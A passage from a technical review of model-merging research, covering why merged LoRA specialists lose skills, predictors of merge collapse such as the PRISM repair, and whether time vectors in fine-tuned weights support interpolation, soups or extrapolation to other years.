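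Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 random groups of eight LoRA models, all trained from Mistral-7B. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its specialist's score. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist's score. In both experiments, the task had a highly significant effect on the loss, but the merging method had no significant effect. No method rescued the failing tasks. The choice of method still mattered somewhat, because a poor one could ruin other tasks, and DARE clearly did worse than averaging on most of the GLUE models.

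To find out what predicts failure, one study merged all 28 pairs of its GLUE specialists made from Qwen2.5-3B. Four measures of conflict between the task vectors, including cosine similarity and the share of weights with different signs, had no significant correlation with the loss under any merging method. With 28 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the test could have missed weaker ones.

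They also ran the specialists on the same 40 inputs and measured the distance between their last-layer activations. This distance did predict the loss (p between 0.001 and 0.006) for every method except DARE. Activations are probably better predictors because they show how a change in the weights affects the model's processing of real inputs. Two updates can look quite different but have nearly the same effect, or look unrelated but affect the output on the same inputs, as in the example with two inputs and two outputs.

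As a practical test, Cao and colleagues replaced the worst task in one group with tasks whose activations were more similar to the others'. The worst loss fell from 71% to 18% and 19% in two new groups. However, they already knew the removed task had collapsed, so some improvement was likely however they chose the replacement.

### A limit on merging

Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem about these distances. Let hᵢ(x) be the activations of specialist i at some layer for input x. The squared distance between two specialists is

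D(i, j)² = average over x of ‖hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)‖²,

and Δ is the largest distance between any two specialists. Any merged model must then differ from at least one specialist by an average squared distance of Δ²/4 or more. This follows from the triangle inequality, since no point can be closer to both ends of a line than half its length.

They also argue that some weighted average of the models keeps the squared distance from every specialist to at most

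Δ² · d/(2(d + 1)),

where d is the number of activations in the layer. For a large layer this is about Δ²/2. The paper's introduction presents this as the smallest achievable distance, but the theorem makes it an upper limit on the best one. The argument also assumes that averaging the weights averages the activations. Cao and colleagues infer this from linear mode connectivity, but they would need something closer to cross-task linearity.

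Even without that assumption, the lower limit of Δ²/4 holds for any model, including one trained on all the tasks together, and joint training usually works well. So a large Δ implies that a merged model must compute something differently from at least one specialist, but not that it must perform worse. The evidence that distance predicts failure comes from the experiments.

### Predicting collapse from the size of the changes

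Lee and colleagues study a more severe failure, in which the merged model performs far worse than its base model. They compared 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning they scored more than 10 points below the base or had a perplexity above 100. The other 15 stayed within about a point of the base or beat it.

Their warning score starts from the variance of the changes to each weight across K specialists:

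I = (average squared change) − (average change)².

I is 0.09 for a weight that two specialists change by 0.3 and −0.3, and 0 for a weight that both change by 0.3. The score is c√(I/K), where I is averaged over the merged weights and c is the coefficient applied to the average task vector. Computing I for a 7-billion-weight model takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. A threshold on the score caught five of the seven destructive merges and raised no false alarms. Lee and colleagues set the threshold using nine of the merges, then predicted the outcomes of fourteen others in advance and got twelve right.

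One of the two misses was a merge of Qwen's coding model with its instruction-tuned version. Both had moved far from the base in nearly the same direction, so the variance was low, yet the merged model scored 39.3 against the base's 68.1. Lee and colleagues merged only the feed-forward layers, and with c at 0.5, these lie roughly halfway between those of the base and the coding model. The two specialists differ little, so the merge more likely failed because the coding model has moved too far from the base for linear mode connectivity to hold between them.

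Simpler measures of size would have caught both misses. The average squared change, with nothing subtracted, correctly separated all 22 merges into harmless and destructive. Two measures of conflict in direction did worse than guessing, because the harmless merges tended to have more conflict than the destructive ones. One harmless merge of eight specialists had more conflict than any other merge, but its changes were tiny. The evidence is narrow, since five of the seven destructive merges involve a Qwen coding model.

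A controlled experiment supports the role of size. Lee and colleagues continued to pretrain two copies of a small Qwen model, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the copies could be merged without harm. After about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, each copy was better in its own field, but the merged model scored 20 points below the base.

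### What the repair recovers

Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors first, then moves every change towards zero by an amount that depends on the layer's variance. Changes smaller than that amount become zero. In the merge of Qwen's mathematics and coding models, only 0.1% of the changes survive, and the update has 2.2% of its original length. These are the scores (%) on two mathematics and two programming tests:

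| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Better of the two specialists | 83.8 | 53.6 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TIES | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
| PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM prevents the collapse but doesn't beat the base model on any of these tests, though it did beat the base by 1 to 3 points in a second programming evaluation with different prompts. Shrinking the plain average to the same length also kept the model at the base's level on a wider set of tasks. Most of the repair therefore seems to come from keeping the model very close to the base. Methods that use data also failed to beat the base. AdaMerging nearly matched it once Lee and colleagues reduced c to 0.1, Fisher merging fell about 20 points below it, and a greedy soup rejected both specialists.

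### Judging an edit by its weights

Cao and colleagues found no link between weight conflict and failure, whereas Lee and colleagues could predict failure from the weights. Their results probably differ because they measured different things. Cao and colleagues merged pairs of specialists that came from one base and had similar training, and their conflict measures are ratios or angles, which ignore the absolute size of the weight changes. They also counted the loss of a single skill as failure, while Lee and colleagues looked for general breakdown. Neither study found that sign conflict predicts failure, although it is one of the main problems TIES was designed to solve.

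Comparing the weights of two models shows how far training moved them and whether it moved them in similar directions. Measuring the distance takes little compute and gives a warning of general collapse. The direction is a poor guide to whether a merge will work, and neither measure shows which skills will survive. Finding that out requires running the edited model on data from each task. For time vectors, that means text from each period, even when the vectors for neighbouring years are similar.

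## Is time a direction in a model's weights?

A model that labels tweets by their author's party can lose much of its accuracy in five years. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on tweets that American politicians wrote in 2015 and tested it on tweets from 2020. Its macro F1 was 48.4 out of 100, compared with 78.0 for a model fine-tuned on 2020 tweets. The newer model also did poorly on tweets from 2015, scoring 45.8 compared with the older model's 91.4.

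To compare tasks, they measure how fast each one decays. Let S(t′ → t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. Then

D(t′ → t) = −[S(t′ → t) − S(t → t)] × sign(t′ − t)

is negative for models trained too early and positive for models trained too late, so steady decay in both directions gives a single rising line. The slope of that line, averaged over the test periods, is the loss for each step of temporal misalignment. It was 7.7 points a year for naming a politician's party but only 0.3 for guessing the star rating of a Yelp review. Deciding whether a name in a tweet belongs to a person, a place or an organisation cost about one point a year, so the fast-changing language of Twitter can't be the whole explanation for the first figure.

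New labels are expensive, so Luu and colleagues tried continued pretraining on unlabelled text from the target period before fine-tuning on the old labels. On the 2020 tweets, this raised the score from 48.4 to 50.8, which closes 8% of the gap to the model with 2020 labels. For identifying which of three outlets published a news article, it raised the score from 52.4 to 53.5, while newer labels gave 88.2. The one clear exception was classifying abstracts of AI papers by conference (two options), where continued pretraining raised the score from 72.0 to 86.0, about as high as new labels did (85.0).

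### A vector for each year and month

Nylund and colleagues looked for a remedy in the weights. They fine-tuned T5 in three sizes (60 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights) on text from one period at a time to make a time vector for each. They used four main datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Years | Training data for each year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | predict the text of news articles | 2012–2016 | 47 million tokens | perplexity |
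| Twitter | predict the text of tweets | 2015–2020 | 72–78 million tokens | perplexity |
| NewsSum | summarise news articles | 2012–2016 | equal-sized sets | ROUGE-L |
| PoliAff | name the party of a politician who tweets | 2015–2020 | equal-sized sets | macro F1 |

They checked for overlap between training and test text and found it in less than 0.1% of the WMT test examples and less than 2% of the tweets. (The check did not cover the web text on which Google had pretrained T5.)

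Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the gap between training and test years grew. For T5-3B, each year of misalignment lowered the average score by 7.7% on PoliAff and 6.4% on NewsSum. Perplexity got worse by 2.9% a year on Twitter but only 0.5% on WMT. The WMT results follow the pattern closely, but the differences are very small.

Performance also follows a yearly cycle. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small on each of 58 months of news and tested every model on every month. In a grid of the results, better scores form stripes every twelve months, because a model trained on one January does relatively well on other Januaries. This is probably due to the weather and annual events such as holidays. Perplexity, where lower is better, averaged 4.36 below the mean when the training and test months were the same. It averaged 0.04 above the mean for the same calendar month in a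 different year, and 0.77 above for pairs that shared neither month nor year. Sharing the calendar month therefore gives about a seventh of the benefit of training on the exact month.

### Do similar vectors mean similar performance?

Time vectors from neighbouring years point in more similar directions than vectors from distant years. Nylund and colleagues correlated this cosine similarity with how well a model from one year did on another. They did the same for vocabulary overlap, the share of the 10,000 most frequent words that two years have in common. The ranges cover the three model sizes:

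| Dataset | Correlation of performance with vector similarity | Correlation of performance with vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|
| WMT (perplexity) | −0.74 to −0.87 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
| NewsSum (ROUGE-L) | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| PoliAff (macro F1) | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

The correlation is negative for perplexity and positive for ROUGE-L and F1 only because lower perplexity is better, while higher ROUGE-L and F1 are better. On all three measures, models do better on years whose vectors resemble their own.

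These correlations are probably somewhat inflated because, judging by the p-values, they include each year's comparison with itself, where the similarity is exactly 1 and the model performs best. Five of the 25 pairs for WMT and NewsSum would be self-comparisons, which provide no evidence about how neighbouring years relate.

Vocabulary overlap was the better predictor on every dataset and at every model size, and computing it doesn't require training a model. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, found something similar with small classifiers. Guan trained ten models with different random seeds on each 60-day window of Reddit posts, to classify the posts by type of misinformation, and on each 90-day window of Yelp reviews, to predict star ratings. Guan then grouped the successive windows into longer periods and compared two predictors of how well models from one period would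 perform on another. On Reddit, the difference in the mix of labels had a rank correlation of −0.88 with performance, compared with −0.62 for the distance between the models' weights. On Yelp, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.29.

A model's weights evidently change with the training period, but they are an indirect record of change over time. Text or labels from two periods predict a model's loss better than the weights do. Time vectors would be most useful where there is no such data, which is the case interpolation is meant for.

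### Mixing the first year and the last

Suppose someone has news from 2012 and 2016 but nothing from the years between. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned one model on each end year and interpolated:

θ(α) = θ_pre + (1 − α)τ_first + ατ_last,

where α is the share of the last year. They then tested the mixture on the years in between. These are the averages for T5-3B:

| Model | WMT perplexity (lower is better) | NewsSum ROUGE-L | PoliAff macro F1 |
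|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.6886 |
| Last year only | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.6967 |
| Half of each (α = 0.5) | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.7765 |
| Best α for each test year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.7941 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.8341 |

The last row is the target, since it shows what a correctly dated model can do. On PoliAff, the better of the two end-year models scores 0.6967 and the half-and-half mixture 0.7765, so the mixture closes

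(0.7765 − 0.6967) / (0.8341 − 0.6967) ≈ 58%

of the gap. The same calculation gives 37% for WMT and 8% for NewsSum.

With the best α for each year, the shares rise to 71%, 47% and 41%. But Nylund and colleagues chose each α using results from the year being tested, which requires data the method is supposed to do without. Most of the apparent success on NewsSum depends on this choice. The half-and-half row is the fairer test because its α was fixed in advance.

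The NewsSum results also show that the 2012 model did 3.5 points better than the 2016 model on the years 2013 to 2015, which are on average equally far from 2012 and 2016. Distance in time can't explain this difference, so something else about the two training sets must matter, such as which publications they contain or how their summaries are written.

PoliAff has a different complication, which is that the balance of parties changed over time. In the data that Luu and colleagues collected, most tweets came from Republicans in 2015 but from Democrats in 2020. When a tweet is ambiguous, a model fine-tuned on the first year will tend to answer "Republican", and one fine-tuned on the last year "Democrat". A mixture of the two probably leans less either way, which suits the years in between. Nylund and colleagues made the yearly sets equal in size but don't mention balancing the parties. Some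 of the eight-point gain could therefore come from a closer match to how common each party is in the data, and Guan's Reddit results suggest that this can matter a lot. Party balance can't explain temporal misalignment in general, though, because performance also collapsed on Luu and colleagues' news publisher task, where they did balance the labels.

The best α gave more weight to the model closer in time to the target year, which was the 2012 model for 2013 and the 2016 model for 2015. Mixing January and December models gave the same pattern for the months between them. This is the study's best evidence that interpolation does something specific to time.

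### Interpolation in a search model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, applied the same formula to Contriever, a small model that finds documents for a query. They fine-tuned it to prefer documents from Wikipedia as it stood at the end of 2018 or 2021, and made another pair for January and December 2023. They then interpolated to the periods in between, setting α by the calendar (0.3 for 2019, for instance). Some queries named the date and others left it implicit. The scores are NDCG@5, on a scale of 100:

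| Test period and query type | Base model | Earlier model | Later model | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, date given | 29.7 | 31.3 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| 2020, date given | 31.3 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 30.6 |
| June 2023, date given | 33.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 | 32.8 |
| 2019, date implicit | 31.0 | 31.2 | 26.5 | 34.4 |
| 2020, date implicit | 31.0 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 33.1 |
| June 2023, date implicit | 32.5 | 32.0 | 28.7 | 31.7 |

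The interpolated model beats both of the models it combines in five of the six rows, which agrees with the results for T5. But the base model, without any fine-tuning, is best in three rows. In those cases, fine-tuning for one date made the model worse on other dates, and interpolation recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the base model. The benchmark may favour the base model somewhat, because Kim and colleagues used Contriever itself to find the documents that count as correct.

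Averaging brings a model closer to its base as a side effect. If two time vectors have the same length L and cosine similarity c, their average has length

L√((1 + c)/2),

which is less than L unless they point in exactly the same direction. With c = 0.5, the average is 13% shorter than either vector. So an interpolated model has also moved less far from the base, and earlier work on averaging fine-tuned models with their bases found that this alone often improves performance on unfamiliar data.

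Kim and colleagues also recorded which documents their models retrieved. As α rose, the dates of these documents moved from 2018 through the middle years to 2021. That looks more like a change in the model's bias toward particular dates than a general improvement, although a model with weaker biases toward 2018 and 2021 would also retrieve more from the years between them. Their theoretical argument for interpolation is that similar training data lead to nearby weights, and that averages of nearby models usually work. This is less specific to time, since it would hold equally well for two samples of text from the same year.

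The same idea can work without changing the weights. *TARDIS* (2025) takes the difference between a model's activations for two periods and adds a fraction of it while the model runs. This also reduced the loss on periods in between.

### Time soups

A mixture of two years might serve the years between them, but many users want one model that works for all years. Nylund and colleagues tried to make one from T5-small by averaging the vectors of every year, either uniformly or with the greedy procedure that keeps a model only if it helps. These are the average scores over all years:

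| Dataset | Best model of one year | Uniform soup | Greedy soup | One model trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (perplexity, lower is better) | 34.45 | 34.70 | 34.45 | 29.17 |
| NewsSum (ROUGE-L) | 38.95 | 33.05 | 38.95 | 40.07 |
| PoliAff (macro F1) | 0.7101 | 0.6078 | 0.7202 | 0.7853 |

The uniform soup did worse than the best single-year model on all three datasets, by ten points on PoliAff. On WMT and NewsSum, the greedy soup scored exactly the same as the best single-year model, presumably because no other models were added to it. Nylund and colleagues conclude that a model that does well across many years lies outside the region that the single-year models enclose.

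That conclusion may be too strong. The model trained on all years saw five or six times as much text as each single-year model, and more text helps whatever its date. A model trained on a fifth of each year's text would separate the effect of more text from the effect of covering every year. T5-small is also hard to average well, because small models generally merge less well than large ones, and Nylund and colleagues trained it with four times the learning rate they used for T5-3B, which tends to harm merged models. They did not try soups of the 3-billion-weight models, for which mixing two years had worked.

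The failure limits how far noise reduction can explain the effects of averaging. If the yearly models differed only by random noise around a common solution, a uniform soup should have beaten them. At this size, the differences between years were evidently too large, or of the wrong kind, to average away.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that multi-year models lie away from the single-year models in weight space. Nylund and colleagues trained T5-small on the months in chronological order and tracked its weights. After the first year, the model's cosine similarity to every single-year vector declined. Measured against its own average, the similarity to each year still peaked when the model had just finished that year's text, so the weights did reflect the order of the training text.

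### Which weights carry the year?

If time were stored in one part of the network, it would be enough to replace that part. Nylund and colleagues tested this by taking a T5-small model fine-tuned on the first year and swapping in some of the weights of the model fine-tuned on the last year. The scores are for the last year:

| Weights taken from the last-year model | WMT perplexity | Twitter perplexity | NewsSum ROUGE-L | PoliAff macro F1 |
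|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.72 | 6.69 | 35.11 | 0.5903 |
| Embeddings | 36.13 | 16.65 | 34.30 | 0.5902 |
| Attention layers | 36.23 | 14.95 | 34.49 | 0.6095 |
| Feed-forward layers | 35.31 | 13.25 | 35.17 | 0.6174 |
| Everything except embeddings | 34.57 | 13.46 | 37.24 | 0.7991 |
| All | 33.51 | 5.79 | 38.89 | 0.7999 |

Swapping the embeddings, the table that turns each word-piece into numbers, made no difference on PoliAff, although one might expect new names and changed meanings to show up there. New names are usually made of old word-pieces, and the later layers have to learn what the combinations stand for.

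Nylund and colleagues suggest that temporal misalignment is to some extent confined to the feed-forward and attention layers, but their PoliAff results are more complicated. The feed-forward layers alone recover 13% of the difference between the two years and the attention layers alone 9%, while all the non-embedding weights together recover almost all of it. The parts adapted to each other during training, and most of their effect appears only when they are all present. Simple arithmetic on weights leaves out this kind of cross term.

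On Twitter, every partial swap at least roughly doubled the perplexity, although the complete models from both years were good. Parts of two good models can work poorly together even when both models come from the same base. Interpolation partly avoids this problem because it moves every weight the same fraction of the way from one model to the other.

### A straight line or a winding path?

The title *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* could mean that fine-tuning on 2014 news leaves a trace of 2014 in the weights, which is true almost by construction. It could also mean that the traces of successive years line up along one direction. Nylund and colleagues make the looser claim that time vectors lie on a manifold (a curved surface or path). They illustrate this with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat page so that near neighbours stay together.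 Neighbouring months appear close to one another in the plot, but UMAP distorts distances, so the plot can't show whether a path is straight.

One can split each year's vector into two parts:

τ_t = c + e_t.

The common part c contains what fine-tuning teaches in any year. For WMT, this includes the format of news and the task itself, since Google pretrained T5 to fill gaps in text rather than continue it. The other part, e_t, is specific to the year. The common part appears to be large, since on WMT a model fine-tuned on the wrong end of the period has a perplexity only about 2% higher than the correctly dated one. Luu and colleagues saw the same with scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2016, where nearly all the benefit of continued pretraining came from training on science papers, whatever their date. Papers from those years raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, and papers from before 2000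 raised it to 66.4.

High similarity between two time vectors therefore says little about time. What matters is how the e_t relate to one another, and there are at least three possibilities. On a straight line, every year adds the same step. On a winding path, each year adds a step in a new direction, at right angles to all earlier ones. If there is no order, each year just has its own unrelated part. For five years, 2012 to 2016, with every step or part of length 1, simple geometry gives these squared distances to the vector for 2014:

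| Arrangement | From 2012 or 2016 | From their average | Closest mixture to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 0 | three quarters 2012 |
| Winding path | 2 | 1 | three quarters 2012 |
| No order | 2 | 1.5 | half and half |

The average is closer to the middle year in every row, including the one where time has no order. If being closer in weights means performing better, averaging 2012 and 2016 should improve performance under all three arrangements.

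The best α is more informative. It shifted towards the nearer year, which is evidence against the last row but is equally consistent with a winding path and a straight line.

Cosine similarity offers a way to tell these two apart. For vectors of equal length L,

‖τ_i − τ_j‖² = 2L²(1 − cos(τ_i, τ_j)).

Doubling the gap between two years quadruples the squared distance between their vectors on a straight line, but only doubles it on a winding path. Nylund and colleagues report that cosine similarity appears to fall linearly with the gap. If the vectors have equal length, the squared distance then rises linearly, which fits the winding path better. This evidence against a single direction is rough, because they judged the trend from a grid of a few years and the vectors may differ in length.

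The monthly stripes are also evidence against time being a single direction. The vectors for different Januaries resemble one another more than their distance in time would suggest, so the path through weight space partly returns each year to where it was. A straight line can't contain a cycle, so describing time in monthly news takes at least a long-term trend and a yearly cycle around it.

Guan's classifiers also trace a path. Once the hidden units of different models had been put in matching order, models from the same time window clustered together, and the clusters fell in chronological order. The most important direction accounted for only 7 to 8% of the variation in the weights, and the top three for about 11%. Much of the rest must come from the random seeds, so these figures don't measure how straight the path is. The first direction accounted for about three to four times as much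 variation as the second, but this doesn't show that the path is straight, because a random walk in many dimensions gives a ratio of about four without having any preferred direction.

Whether the path is straight hardly matters for the years between two known ones, but it matters a great deal beyond the last known year, because you can't tell from a winding path where it will turn next.

### More than one sense of the present

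A model can also be up to date in one respect and out of date in another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year that a model treats as the present in two ways. The first uses verb tense. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a future year, with "is" or "will". The model's associative current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, it was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The second method prompts the model directly for the current year, and its answer is the declarative current year.

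Naming a different year in the model's instructions changed the declarative year to the intended one for 94.6% of 351 target years, but changed the associative year to the intended one for only 1.7%. Low-rank edits to the weights could bring the associative year within six years of a target, but left the declarative year almost unchanged. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction linking years to verb tense in the activations of a 7-billion-weight model. This direction controls whether the model treats a year as past, which is much narrower than the vocabulary and events that time vectors pick up.

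Lower perplexity on 2014 news doesn't imply that a model will treat 2014 as the present. Nylund and colleagues did not test whether it does, and their method may well change the words a model expects without changing its answer when asked what year it is.

### The missing comparison

Averaging two models from the same year would help show how much of the gain from interpolation is due to time. For example, one could fine-tune two models on separate samples of 2012 tweets or news, average them, and test the result on 2014 data. If this average improved on the two original models as much as the mixture of 2012 and 2016 does, the gain would come from averaging itself. If it improved much less, some of the gain would come from combining different years.

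Nylund and colleagues could not make this comparison because they trained every model with one random seed, citing the cost. Their tables therefore have no error bars, and readers cannot tell whether an improvement of 0.07 in perplexity or 0.3 in ROUGE-L is larger than the difference between two runs. *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, a more recent paper on change over time by Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer, used five seeds for each of 15 ways to split the data when fine-tuning six models to detect events in Early Modern Dutch archives.

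A second comparison would scale down a single year's vector to the length of the average, to check whether the mixture works only because it is closer to the base. A third, for PoliAff, would use equal numbers of Republican and Democratic tweets in every year. All of these would take little computing on PoliAff, which also has the largest gain to explain, because fine-tuning T5-3B on one year of it took about 15 minutes.

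## Can weight arithmetic carry a model into a later period?

Interpolation needs labelled data from both ends of a gap. It can't help someone in 2020 whose newest labelled tweets date from 2015. That person can still collect plenty of unlabelled tweets from 2020, because raw text is available long before anyone labels it. Nylund and colleagues use such text in an analogy like the one that turned a model for Amazon reviews into one for Yelp, with years in place of websites:

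τ_k ≈ α₁τ_j + (α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM).

Here j is the year with labels, k is the target year, and LM marks a vector from fine-tuning on unlabelled text. To update a 2015 party classifier to 2020, they proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on politicians' labelled tweets from 2015 and subtract the base. This gives τ_j.
2. Fine-tune the base model to predict the text of ordinary tweets from 2015, and separately from 2020. Subtracting the base gives τ_j^LM and τ_k^LM.
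3. Multiply the two language-modelling vectors by their coefficients and subtract the older from the newer. The result should represent how the language of tweets has changed.
4. Add this difference and α₁τ_j to the base model.

The second step requires text from the target year, so the analogy can only adapt a model to a year that has already begun. Continued pretraining uses the same kind of text, and Luu and colleagues found that it helped only a little with politicians' tweets. Nylund and colleagues compare the analogy only with the unedited old model, so their results don't show whether it uses the text better than continued pretraining does.

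"Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models" used weight arithmetic to update a 2012 news summariser to each year from 2013 to 2016, and a 2015 party classifier to each year from 2016 to 2020. The edited models usually did better than the old ones, and the gain grew with the distance between the years. The two larger T5 models gained more than T5-small, which did not improve on party classification (PoliAff). On that task, T5-large improved for 2019 and 2020 but did worse than the unedited model for 2016 and 2017. Two other tasks, identifying news publishers and AI conferences, gave broadly similar but less consistent results.

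### Picking the best of 324

For each target year, Nylund and colleagues tried nine values of α₁ (0.6 to 2.2) and six each of α₂ and α₃ (0.1 to 0.6), and they report the best of the 324 resulting models. The unedited model was not among them, because α₂ and α₃ were never zero. For 2016 and 2017, even the best edited T5-large did worse than the unedited one, so all 324 edits did harm.

As with the analogy for reviews, finding the best model takes some labelled examples from the target, and a fair comparison would let the old model train on them too. Picking the best of 324 models also makes the analogy look better than it is, because some settings score well by chance. Many of the models are nearly the same, so this bias is smaller than it would be for 324 independent attempts. Tuning the coefficients on 2016 and applying them unchanged to 2017 would avoid both problems.

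Nylund and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. They set α₂ and α₃ to zero, leaving only the old task vector multiplied by α₁. The most puzzling result is that this "scaling only" edit beat the unedited model on many tasks, even though it uses nothing from the target year. The full analogy generally did best, especially over long gaps, but it had 36 times as many settings to choose from.

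Scaling alone could help in at least two ways. Setting α₁ below 1 moves the model back towards its base, which often improves performance on unfamiliar data, while setting it above 1 moves the model further than fine-tuning did, which could help if the original training was too short. Any improvement may also be partly due to chance, because α₁ is chosen as the best of nine values. One of these is α₁ = 1, so the best scaled model can never score below the unedited one on the data used for the choice.

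The bracketed part of the formula can also help for reasons unrelated to the year. Splitting each language-modelling vector into its common part c and its yearly part e gives

α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM = (α₂ − α₃)c + α₂e_k − α₃e_j.

The common part, c, cancels only if α₂ equals α₃, as in 6 of the 36 pairs that Nylund and colleagues tried. With α₂ = 0.6 and α₃ = 0.1, half of c remains, so the edit also makes the model better (or worse) at tweets or news in general. A useful control would have been the difference between language-modelling vectors from two samples of the same year.

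*TARDIS*, which shifts a model's activations by a multiple of the difference between two periods, also uses unlabelled text from the target period. One or two hundred examples are enough to compute the difference. With the yearly T5-small models that Nylund and colleagues trained, average accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.7% on PoliAff, from 83.8% to 85.9% on AI conferences and from 78.5% to 79.0% on news publishers. The best multiples on validation data were 3, 1 and −2, so for publishers it helped to push the activations away from the target year. According to *TARDIS*, a positive multiple corrects for a change in the mix of labels, which was severe in the first two datasets. A negative multiple makes new vocabulary look more like the text the model was trained on, which matters more when the labels are balanced. Repeating the step from one year to the next can produce a vector for a year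 with no text, but these extrapolated vectors occasionally made performance collapse.

### Prediction without any future data

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, study what is possible when nothing from the future is available, neither labels nor raw text. They fine-tune a model on one period after another, starting each round from the weights that the previous round produced, and save a checkpoint each time. At time t they have the checkpoints θ₁ to θ_t and the data for period t, but no longer the older data. From these they try to construct weights for later periods. They used six datasets:

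| Data | Task | Years | Model | How far ahead they test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | predict the text | 2012–2016, by month | T5-small and T5-large | 12 months |
| NewsSum | summarise articles | 2012–2016, by month | T5-small and T5-large | 12 months |
| HuffPost | name a headline's topic | 2012–2018 | DistilBERT, a small language model | 3 years |
| Scientific papers | name the subject from the title | 2007–2022 | DistilBERT | 6 years |
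| FMoW | name the land use in a satellite image | 2002–2017 | DenseNet-121, an image classifier | 6 years |
| Yearbook | guess gender from a school portrait | 1930–2013 | a four-layer image classifier | 10 years |

The methods have to beat the latest checkpoint, θ_t, which costs nothing to make. Averaging combines all the checkpoints so far, either equally or with more weight on recent ones. Downscaling multiplies every weight of the latest model by a number slightly below 1. (This moves the model towards zero, not towards its base.) Taylor extrapolation continues in the direction of the most recent change:

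θ_new = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_(t−1)).

The name comes from treating the weights as a smooth function of time and keeping only the first-order term of its Taylor series, the slope. Setting α = 1 adds the last step to the weights again, while α = 0 leaves them unchanged.

To choose α without future data, Madaan and colleagues rehearse the prediction on a period they already know:

1. Go back one period and pretend that θ_(t−1) is the latest model.
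2. Use the older checkpoints to construct candidate weights for period t, one for each value of α.
3. Score the candidates on held-out data from period t and keep the best α.
4. Apply that α to the real latest model and test the result on later periods.

This test is much stricter than the one for time analogies because the data used to choose the coefficient predate the data used to evaluate it.

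No method reliably beat the latest model. These are the average accuracies (%) on the four classification datasets, over five runs:

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | Scientific papers | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of all checkpoints | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Latest model, downscaled | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Taylor extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
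| One model trained on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

Averaging lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and Taylor extrapolation lowered it by 4 to 20. Setting α = 0 would have given back the latest model, so extrapolating was clearly worse than using that model unchanged. On FMoW, the model trained on all data so far beat the latest one by half a point, but that difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

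The news results had the same pattern. Madaan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small by year for summarisation and tested it on the next two years. Average perplexity was 7.58 for the latest model, 9.27 for the extrapolated one and 7.56 for the downscaled one. In the second year, the downscaled model was about 1% better than the latest model, with a perplexity of 7.59 compared with 7.66.

### What downscaling corrects

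Downscaling was the only method that didn't make the news models worse. It multiplied the weights of T5-small by 0.957 and those of T5-large by 0.988. Madaan and colleagues attribute its small benefit to reduced overconfidence. Sequential fine-tuning made the weights steadily larger, and larger weights tend to make a model give its preferred answers more extreme probabilities.

This would also explain why downscaling helped with perplexity but not with accuracy. Perplexity rises sharply when the model gives the right word a tiny probability, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked first. If so, downscaling makes the model's predictions about the later period less confident without adapting the model to that period. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant might work just as well.

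The rehearsal procedure picks a new coefficient at every step, but for this result Madaan and colleagues used one value per model size for all months and both news tasks. They chose each value by a random search between 0.9 and 1, and it isn't clear which months they searched on.

### Why the best step was often short or backwards

Madaan and colleagues tested whether extrapolation had failed only because α was chosen using past data. For the summarisation models, they made an exception to their own rule and chose α using validation data from the future. The best value varied erratically from month to month and was often below 1 or even negative.

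They take this as a sign that interpolation is sometimes better than extrapolation. That is right for negative values of α. For example, α = −1/3 gives a weighted average of two thirds of the latest model and one third of the one before. But a value between 0 and 1 still moves the model beyond its latest checkpoint, by less than the previous step.

A simple calculation shows how both cases can arise. Suppose the ideal weights for each month lie on a straight line, one constant step apart, and the step has squared length D. Fine-tuning finds the ideal weights plus an error of squared length E, unrelated from one month to the next. The error includes the random order of the examples and whatever was peculiar to that month's news. The latest step then contains the real change plus two errors, and the coefficient that on average brings the model closest to next month's ideal weights is

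α = (D − E)/(D + 2E).

Without any error, the best α is 1. It falls to 0.5 when the error is half as long as the real step, to 0 when they are equally long, and to −1/3 when the error is twice as long. Extrapolation magnifies the errors along with the trend, while averaging two checkpoints cancels part of them. The real change in the news over a single month is small, so the errors can easily exceed it.

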